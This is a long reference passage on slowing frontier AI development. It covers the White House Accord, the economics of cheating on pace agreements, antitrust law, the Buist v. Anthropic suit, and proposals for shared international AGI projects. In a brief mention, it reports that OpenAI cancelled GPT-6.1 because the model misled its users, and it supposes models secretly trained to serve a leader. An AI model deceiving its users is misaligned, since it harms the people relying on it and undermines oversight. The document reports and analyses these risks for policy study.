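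In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned from agreements to legislation, proposing a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

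### The standards body and the White House Accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing what became the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The companies first wanted the authority to have federal oversight but later decided to go ahead without it, Stan reports.

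The change matters because FINRA, on which the AI body is based, gets much of its power from the government. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels can no longer do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A laboratory expelled from the AI body could go on training and selling models as before.

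Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection in the voluntary one-page agreement. Each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

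The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that they did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one had a much more demanding auditor.

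On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls must cover "critical areas", but the companies and officials had not fully defined these, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before the scope of the audit is settled.

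The table shows how far each proposal had got by early December.

| Proposal | Latest status | Does it limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | OpenAI and Anthropic support it | No, but it requests tools for doing so |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to follow | No |
| Limits agreed among democratic countries | Amodei has outlined a law | Yes, if Congress passes one |
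| Agreement with China | Steps towards an incident hotline | No |
| Standards body | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Unknown |
| White House Accord | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | No |

The federal government could still ask for more. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The deadline therefore falls around the start of February.

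### Why a slowdown is harder to keep than an audit

The companies will probably keep most of their promises under the Accord, because the promises require little of them. An auditor's fee is tiny compared with the price of a training run, and a laboratory gains no customers by refusing to form an internal team. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway, and that agreements which demand more also need stronger enforcement.

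A slower pace would demand much more of laboratories than common rules would. A laboratory that cheated on a slowdown could win its rivals' customers, attract their researchers and use its better model in its own research. Because leads are short, even a little cheating could change which laboratory is ahead.

Economists who study cartels ask how long a member can cheat before the others find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory earns $100 million a month while everyone keeps to the agreed pace, $160 million while it secretly goes faster, and $70 million once the others have noticed and everyone is racing again. Let δ be the value it puts on a dollar earned next month compared with one earned now, and T the number of months before the others notice. The laboratory does better by keeping its promise if

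δ^T ≥ (160 − 100) / (160 − 70) = 2/3.

If δ is 0.95, the laboratory will keep its promise as long as the others would notice cheating within seven months. But a laboratory that expects someone to win the race soon will care less about later profits, which means a lower δ. If δ is 0.8, the others would have to notice within one month. If the cheater expected a lasting lead that earned it more than $100 million a month even after discovery, the threat of renewed racing would not deter it at all. An agreement on pace is therefore weakest when laboratories believe AI is about to automate research, which is also when Amodei most wants one.

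#### How rivals would notice

Whether rivals could notice a breach within a month depends on what they have agreed. Everyone can see when a company releases a model. Outsiders can see large data centres and estimate how much power they use, but the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. A laboratory can also speed up without more computing power, for example by finding a more efficient training method, and nobody outside would know.

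Embedded evaluators could see much of this. A useful rule would give them something definite to check, such as whether a training run above a certain size had started before the laboratory finished its safety tests. A rule that companies should not progress "too fast" would lead to arguments about what counted as progress. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but bank supervisors are backed by a regulator. An evaluator invited by a laboratory can report a breach only if the terms of access allow it, and the laboratory might ask an awkward evaluator to leave.

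#### What would happen to a cheat

The Accord has no penalties. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The Paris call has the same weakness, since according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

General law might punish some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and antitrust law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often done so over privacy promises. A listed company such as Anthropic can also face lawsuits if it misleads shareholders. These remedies would work against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but would do little against one that openly announced it was leaving.

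The only punishment left is for the other laboratories to speed up again. This hurts the laboratory that cheated, but it also hurts those that kept their word and brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent.

#### Companies outside the agreement

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, and no Chinese laboratory signed it either. The missing signatures matter little for audits, because auditing a company makes it safer whatever the others do, but they limit what a slowdown can achieve.

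Suppose the leaders halved their pace while open-weight developers, many of them Chinese and about four months behind, kept theirs. The open-weight developers would catch up after eight months and then set the pace. By then, the leaders would be four months behind where they would otherwise have been. On these assumptions, a slowdown by the leaders alone would gain about four months, or nearly eight if the gap is as large as it appears in some private tests. Amodei hopes for a year or two.

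The followers might also slow down, since they copy some of what the leaders do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips, improve protection against theft and act against distillation. If these measures widened the gap, American laboratories could slow down for longer without losing their lead. But the measures also give China less reason to believe the slowdown is about safety, which may make the third step of his plan harder.

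An agreement would need few members at first, which counts in its favour. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Two companies can monitor each other more easily than twenty can. But the close scores on public tests suggest that at least Google would also have to take part.

### What American antitrust law forbids

A pact between two or three leading companies is also what antitrust authorities look for. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids restraints of trade only when at least two parties agree to them, so a laboratory may slow down by itself. It may even do so because it has seen a rival slow down, which is how companies avoid a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But companies can break the law without signing anything, because a judge or jury can infer an agreement from messages, meetings and behaviour that would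 make no sense without one.

Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Some kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning the plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies cannot defend it by arguing that they had good reasons. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way. These cases take years and cost a lot, but the companies usually win.

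Courts applying the rule of reason give safety less weight than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price for new work. It argued that engineers who bid low would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception for industries where competition might be dangerous. The association was in effect arguing that competition would cause a race to the bottom, so the precedent makes it harder for laboratories to defend an agreement on a slower pace by citing safety.

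The criminal penalties are fines of up to $100 million for a company, or more in some cases, and up to ten years in prison for individuals, although prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for plain cartels. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If an illegal delay made a service worth $2 a month less to each of 50 million subscribers for six months, their losses would be $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

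#### Three limited protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended to production and standards, helps with joint research. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, they also pay only actual losses if they lose in court, or $600 million in the example. But the protection does not cover most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. Laboratories could use the act for a joint project on detecting deception in models, but not for a promise to delay their own training runs.

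The second source of protection is the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the FTC reasoned that this information is usually technical, like the signature of a malicious file, and that it does not help companies coordinate what they charge or produce, unlike current prices or business plans. Companies can rely on the same reasoning for many warnings about AI, but the statement does not mention dangerous model behaviour, and the agencies wrote it with attacks on computer networks in mind.

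Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*. They describe a plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and several other drug companies that it would not object to their sharing information about manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The department had promised quick answers to such requests during the pandemic, so a review can take less time than an AI model stays at the frontier. However, the department can change its mind later, and customers can still sue.

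Government involvement offers stronger protection against antitrust claims. Competitors can legally lobby together for a law that would restrict all of them, because the courts treat this as petitioning the government, and they can obey the law once it exists. Stock exchanges and brokers have sometimes been immune from antitrust claims when the Securities and Exchange Commission actively supervised their rules. Dropping federal oversight may have let the three laboratories set up their standards body more quickly, but it has also made this defence harder for them to use.

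### A vulnerability, a test and a delay

The law treats three kinds of cooperation quite differently.

| What the laboratories do | How a court would probably judge it | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Rule of reason | They exchange business plans along with the warning |
| Adopt a common test | Rule of reason | The test shuts out a competitor |
| Agree to delay training | Uncertain, possibly illegal per se | Customers wait longer for better models |

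Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that makes several companies' models write malicious software, and warns OpenAI. Both companies can then fix their models, which makes them safer for customers, and neither has limited what it sells, so it would be hard to show any harm to competition. If the warning concerned a cyber threat, the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might also protect it while that act remains in force. The antitrust risk would arise if the same engineers also discussed when each company planned to release its next model, so companies usually have a lawyer set the agenda and limit who takes part.

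A common test has more potential for abuse. Suppose the standards body adopts a test of whether agents stay within their instructions, and members agree not to release a model that fails. Customers would benefit from a reliable way to compare models. But if the test worked only with the software the three founders used, a newcomer with an equally safe model might fail it.

Something similar happened with electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading producer of steel conduit. The Court noted that the association's members had a financial interest in the result, and that the law can tolerate private standards only if the procedure prevents such members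 from biasing them.

The laboratories could reduce this risk by letting universities, customers and smaller developers help write the tests, publishing the reasons for each standard and allowing appeals. Congress has limited damages against standards bodies that work in roughly this way, but not against the companies that take part. The risk would be lower still if the standards body published the test and the result but let each laboratory decide whether to release its model. Customers could then avoid models that had failed, although a laboratory in a hurry might release one anyway.

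The third case is the hardest. Suppose three laboratories agree not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. Customers would wait longer for better models, and none of the three would have to fear losing business to the others in the meantime. A court could see this as an ordinary restriction of output and condemn it per se. But judges are reluctant to use the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience with, and a pause to prevent a catastrophe would be new to them. They might choose the rule of reason instead, but the laboratories would still have to overcome the engineers' case.

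They could argue that the delay produces a better product, because a model that attacks other people's computers is defective. They could add David Lawrence's argument that a catastrophe would reduce output far more than a delay. These arguments would be more convincing for a short delay to fix a particular flaw shared by all three models than for a general slowdown. Even then, the plaintiffs could reply that each company was free to wait until it had fixed its own model.

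In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation to share patents on the equipment. They settled without admitting the charge and promised not to restrict one another's work on pollution control. An AI agreement would aim to promote safety rather than delay it, but the case shows why officials do not simply take an industry's word that a joint timetable serves the public.

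### Europe and the clean-exhaust cartel

European law is similar but more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement only if it improves products or promotes technical progress, customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Preventing harm to people who are not customers does not clearly count as a benefit to customers. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

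The case of the European carmakers mentioned at the start of this reference shows where cooperation ends and collusion begins. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by spraying a liquid called AdBlue into it. For more than five years they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between AdBlue refills. Each could therefore be sure that the others would not offer cleaner cars than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million between them. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

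The Commission told the companies that it had no concerns about some of their cooperation, including their common design for the filler neck, their discussions of quality standards for the liquid and their joint development of dosing software. By rough analogy, AI laboratories would be allowed to agree on a format for incident reports or build testing software together, but not to agree that nobody will exceed the minimum level of safety. A minimum standard is much safer legally if each company remains free to do better and to advertise the fact.

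### The case of Buist v. Anthropic

The four subscribers who sued the laboratories in September have raised these questions in an American court. Their claims in *Buist v. Anthropic* are allegations, and they would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down and that the agreement harmed customers.

The most obvious evidence of an agreement would be the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay, since competitors can make one without meeting in secret. The FTC has sometimes acted against a company for inviting its rivals to collude even when nobody accepted. In 2006, for example, it settled with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which the company would stop undercutting its competitor.

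But Valassis named specific prices and customers, whereas none of the AI companies named a date, a model or an amount of computing power. "Dario is right" is an opinion about what the industry should do. Altman's one definite commitment, to admit outside evaluators, does not reduce what OpenAI sells. Amodei wrote that parts of his plan would need government support, which could suggest that he did not expect his rivals to agree privately, or that he knew such an agreement would be illegal.

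The companies' behaviour since then does not look much like a joint slowdown. OpenAI had already resumed training and released a new model before Anthropic announced its own delay. If they had agreed on a common pace, at least one seems to have broken the agreement almost at once. The plaintiffs might learn more from private messages if the court lets the case go far enough for them to obtain any. The three laboratories began talking about a standards body before the essay, and if they discussed release dates in those talks, that would help the plaintiffs far more than a post on social media.

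Losses would also be difficult to calculate. The plaintiffs would have to show what models they would have had without the alleged agreement and how much more those models would have been worth. OpenAI could answer that it cancelled GPT-6.1 because the model misled its users, and that customers lost nothing by not getting it.

The lawsuit discourages cooperation whether its claims are weak or strong. The companies' lawyers will now expect every joint meeting to be cited in a complaint, and they may advise against even exchanges that antitrust law plainly allows.

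### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The Banks–Schiff proposal in the Senate would exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. Its supporters hoped to pass it through the annual defence bill, but that bill was still unsettled in early December, so laboratories could not yet rely on the exemption.

Critics consider an exemption either needless or self-serving. It may be needless because the law already allows laboratories to share vulnerabilities, do joint research and write open standards, and a company worried about breaking it can ask for a business review letter. The law probably does forbid private agreements to slow down, but those are the agreements customers most need protection from. Leading companies could use them to save money, keep newcomers behind them and postpone models that would make their existing products obsolete. David Sacks has accused OpenAI and Anthropic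 of using safety to build a cartel, and Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale.

Antitrust exemptions can also outlast their purpose. Congress gave insurers a broad one in 1945, partly to let them pool records of past losses. It didn't remove most of that exemption for health insurers until 2021, though it could easily have written a narrower one covering only data sharing at any time.

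Supporters can answer that cooperation may be too risky even if it is probably legal. A letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs, and the threat of triple damages can discourage a company from sending a warning that does not benefit it. A clear exemption for warnings and tests would do the public little harm, since customers do not benefit when rivals are unaware of each other's flaws. Congress accepted this argument for cyber threats in 2015, rather than treating the 2014 statement as enough.

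An exemption for agreements on pace is harder to defend, but supporters can point out that the alternatives are slow. Ordinary laws take years, and Amodei argues that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. If the danger is as close as he believes, a delay of several months could matter more than the loss to customers.

The two kinds of exemption should therefore be separate. An exemption for sharing information about vulnerabilities, incidents and tests could apply automatically, as long as it excluded prices, customers and release dates. An agreement to slow development would need a public official to check that the danger justified it, approve it before it took effect and end it when the danger had passed. Otherwise, the companies with the most to gain from a delay would decide how long it lasted.

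American law already has a procedure of roughly this kind. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can arrange for companies to make voluntary agreements to deal with a threat to national defence, and those who follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and officials attend the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It would spare the laboratories and their customers from having to guess what a court might decide.

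To use it to slow AI, an administration would have to treat rapid AI progress as a threat to national defence, but Trump regards rapid progress as the way to win. His officials could more easily approve an agreement on securing models against theft, or on keeping agents inside their test environments, because neither would require an American company to fall behind.

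## Would a single shared project do better?

An agreement to slow down is hard to keep because each laboratory could gain by breaking it. A single shared project would avoid this problem by merging the rivals, which would then have no reason to race each other. Researchers have proposed several shared projects, with two different purposes. Some would be the only project allowed to train frontier models. Others would be public competitors to the American and Chinese companies, so the race would continue with one more developer.

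### Projects without rivals

Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work as well as people. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest version. Governments would sign a treaty to set up one highly secure facility and ban everyone else from training models with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Cloud companies, which already track what their customers use, would block larger training runs. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, presents the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI.

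The suggested limit was 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Switzerland's Apertus model used almost seven times that amount, so it would have been illegal. Governments could set a higher limit today, but Hausenloy and colleagues expect that they would have to lower it over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. The ban would then apply to smaller and smaller developers. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to it.

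Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a shared project designed to be acceptable to the United States. Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, modelled it on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares. Four of these founders, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already exchange intelligence with the United States. Chipmakers depend on the other four, which are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Later investors could buy some of the remaining shares, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would receive a share.

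The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as whether to release a model's parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The project would hire existing laboratories to do the work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed project would belong to the United States alone. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China similarly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

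### Public competitors

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources much as European countries pool resources for particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva (quoted in The Next Web, 2024). Six months later, the think tank Centre for Future Generations set out a detailed plan in *Building CERN for AI*. The institution it describes would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Representatives of the member states would set its strategy, and companies could only advise. It would publish its safer models openly, license the parameters of riskier ones to approved companies and keep the most dangerous on its own servers.

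In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of middle-sized economies, in Europe and beyond. They fear that without one, these countries will either depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier could cut off, or do without and fall behind. Few could afford to develop frontier models alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion.

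The partners would start far behind the United States, which in October 2025 had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partners can compensate with less expensive research approaches, a focus on reliability and better recruitment. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have moved to American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

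| Design | Members | Who pays | Who decides | Private laboratories | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | Member states | A treaty body | Banned from frontier training | All signatories, after safety checks |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The US and eight founders, then others | Members and investors | The US on most questions, founders jointly on major ones | Work as contractors | Members, with limited access for countries that stop frontier training |
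| US national project | The United States | The federal government | The US government | Barred from the most advanced work | Whoever the US government chooses |
| CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | The EU, member states and companies | Member states | Free to compete, advise and buy licences | Everyone, except for dangerous models |
| Middle-power partnership | Economies outside the US and China with AI skills | Members, in money, computing or staff | Member states, with freedom for managers | Free to compete or build on the models | Members, probably under licence |

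No government is known to have fully funded any of these designs. The European Commission has come closest with RAISE, a scheme to support AI in science that it started in November 2025 with a €107 million pilot. That is about a third of one per cent of the budget proposed for CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations thought RAISE could grow into the research hub of the larger institution it proposed. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the single research centre Europe needs. Forethought does not plan to continue most of its work on the subject (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

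### Ending the race or moving it

In the race model described earlier, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Merging the leading companies would remove that pressure between them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees but argues that the benefit would probably be limited. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and governments could instead use regulation to restrain separate companies. A merger would also end some of the good effects competition has on safety, such as companies publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

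The larger uncertainty is how China would respond. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work. But China could merge its own laboratories, try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. If pooling added six months to the lead and China's response removed six, there would be no extra time for safety work, and the two governments would be more hostile to each other.

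The merger might not add six months. By Gan's formula, tripling a laboratory's computing power would save it about five and a half months out of 18. Bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas could cancel much of that saving.

A project that included China would avoid the problem, and the United States once proposed something like it for nuclear technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. No country could veto punishment for cheating. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the existing bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the plan failed.

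The MAGIC consortium would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. American companies would have to stop frontier training, and China would have to let foreigners check its data centres. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers international cooperation on AI nearly impossible at present, partly because China cannot accept outside access to its models' parameters and training. It thinks a serious agreement may come only after a crisis. The American and Chinese governments have recently taken encouraging steps towards an incident hotline, but this doesn't require either to give up much.

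### One place to guard

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. In the earlier example, a method known to four laboratories had an 18.5 per cent chance a year of being stolen. Merging them into one equally secure project would cut that to 5 per cent.

That advantage holds only if thieves try no harder than before. A foreign government that knew all the best work was in one place would probably concentrate its spies there, and if the risk rose above 18.5 per cent, the merger would make theft more likely. A successful thief would also get everything at once. Forethought adds that a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced, and that the government could help several companies with security without merging them.

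Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large secrets can be kept. The United States hid the project's purpose starting in 1942, even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it hid the work much better from the public than from the Soviet Union, its main future rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb weeks before the first test in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb anyway, but the secrecy did not give the United States a long monopoly.

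### Would anyone press pause?

Forethought argues that even a few months' pause at the right moment could be hugely valuable, and that a project with a secure lead could take one. To get that lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It would therefore speed up AI development at first, in the hope of slowing it later.

The people running a single shared project would have to choose to stop, and Forethought warned in a 2024 note that this is politically difficult when the project's purpose is to beat China. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, and after years of effort many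 also wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

The MAGIC consortium would have a clearer rule for stopping. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and build more capable ones only if it succeeded. This would restrain it, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. If the consortium kept its rule, it might stop for many years, and countries that had joined for medical discoveries and economic growth would press it to settle for weaker evidence.

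A pause does not require a permanent joint project. Another of Forethought's 2026 proposals would have the United States stop frontier development for a month once AI crossed an agreed level of capability, and call other countries together to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could enforce this.

### Shared mistakes

If every hospital, bank and ministry used models from one project, a fault in its training could reach them all. Several separate developers are more likely than one to notice such a fault. If three laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of overlooking a flaw, the chance that all three overlook it is one in a thousand. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each could compare the other's results with its own, whereas a sole developer would have no similar developer to compare itself with.

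The calculation changes if a single failure anywhere could be an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose that each developer runs an independent 2 per cent risk of causing one. With three developers, the risk that at least one does so is 5.9 per cent. Having more projects therefore helps with ordinary faults but makes an irreversible failure more likely, and people who fear loss of control over AI tend to have irreversible failures in mind.

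CERN has faced both problems. In September 2008, nine days after it first sent a beam around the Large Hadron Collider, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and stopped the machine for 14 months. Meanwhile, an older, weaker collider near Chicago kept running. But CERN had built two large general-purpose detectors with different designs, run by separate teams. When both found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists could be much more confident in the result.

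The US government took a similar precaution with nuclear weapons in 1952, when it founded a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. A joint AI project could likewise have two teams train separate models and examine each other's work. But the teams would still share a budget and a chain of command, so their leaders could silence both to avoid embarrassment.

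### Sharing the gains

One argument for a single shared project is fairness. Countries that could never afford a frontier laboratory would have a right to some of the project's benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues hope to begin by sharing scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would also concentrate power. Rival companies have to sell good products cheaply to many people or lose business, but a sole developer could keep its best models for itself and the government supervising it. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose misconduct, such as someone secretly training the models to be loyal to a particular leader. At worst, a small group could use the models to seize power permanently.

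A project could license its models to many companies, which would adapt and sell them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby or buy newspapers. Forethought doubts that these rules would last, because leaders with so much power could ignore them. A monopoly could overcharge its customers just by changing its policy, because they would have no competitor to switch to. For this reason, the 2024 note concludes that merging Western AGI development would probably be harmful, although it calls the question very uncertain. It also puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

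Forethought's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives. The two conclusions are compatible, because several governments might restrain one another, while a purely American project would lack that check. All founding members would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres, for example if the United States tried to take them over after achieving AGI. But half the data centres would be on American soil, and an ally would need great confidence to use its switch against the country that protects it.

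Intelsat is a more hopeful example. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed some support from allies for important decisions. In return for these favourable initial terms, it promised to renegotiate them later. From 1973 its share could not exceed 40 per cent, and its company Comsat had to stop managing the satellite system and hand over that role. However, everyone had expected America's technical lead in satellites to shrink. The United States would have less reason to keep such a promise if AGI made it stronger each year.

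### Fast and slow precedents

A lead in AI typically lasts weeks, so a project that took ten years to organise would be useless to anyone who expects AGI soon. Earlier projects moved at very different speeds.

| Project | Who was in charge | Time to a first major result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army | 1942 to 1945: first atomic explosion |
| CERN | Member states with one vote each | 1954 to 1957: first accelerator |
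| Intelsat | Members, with an American majority at first | 1964 to 1965: first satellite |
| Airbus | National aircraft companies with government loans | 1970 to 1974: first airliner in service |
| ITER | Seven members, including the EU | 2006 to 2034 or later: first research |
| Baruch Plan | A UN authority | Proposed in 1946 and never founded |

The fastest projects had one dominant government or started with most of the technology. For example, Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the members signed their agreement. The members also signed quickly because the United States negotiated with a small group of allies and put off the hardest questions.

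ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows what can happen when members share the work more evenly. Each member makes many of its components at home so that its own companies gain experience, and some large parts did not fit together properly. In 2006 the members expected to start the reactor in about 2016. Construction had been estimated at about €5 billion, but the cost has since passed €20 billion. Fusion is also very difficult, so politics does not explain the whole delay.

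Airbus had similar trouble with its A380. German and French engineers used incompatible versions of the same design software, so the wiring did not fit and deliveries slipped by about two years. But Airbus is also the best precedent for a middle-power partnership. European countries that could not match Boeing on their own jointly built a company that did, although it took until 2003 to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year. Airbus gave airlines a second supplier and left competition in place.

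An AI partnership would have much less time and would have to keep spending. CERN for AI's three-year budget is close to the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 alone, and those companies have since raised their spending plans. Hiring would also be difficult. EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing body, was operating ten months after it was proposed, but auditors found that it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023 because it struggled to recruit specialists.

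### Openness inside, secrecy outside

CERN's founding agreement requires it to publish its results and forbids military work. These terms suit particle physics because no member loses money or security when others read the results. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, but armed forces kept separate satellites. American export controls also stopped Intelsat from obtaining some military technology. A frontier AI project would have both commercial and military secrets in the same model.

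The MAGIC consortium would restrict knowledge even among its own scientists. They would work in separate compartments on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Reviewers would check research before other member states saw it. One reason for this secrecy is that a safety method could be dangerous if misused. For example, a technique that makes small, well-understood models as capable as large ones might also make the large ones far more capable.

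Such rules would undo part of the benefit of pooling, because scientists in one compartment could repeat an experiment that had already failed in another. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a central project could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead. The Centre for Future Generations proposes separating the work by risk. Universities across Europe could join the less sensitive projects, while small permanent teams did the dangerous work in secure buildings. Only full members would have access to the most sensitive models.

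The Intelsat-style project would encrypt a model's parameters and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. A commenter in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that member countries would also have less reason to build and openly release their own frontier models. But splitting the parameters protects only stored copies. The model has to be unlocked in a data centre to be used, and whoever controls the building might then copy it.

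Members would also worry that a partner could stop sharing. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain expected to keep exchanging nuclear information after the war. Congress ended most of the exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally that closed its own laboratories to join an AI project might find it much harder to start again.

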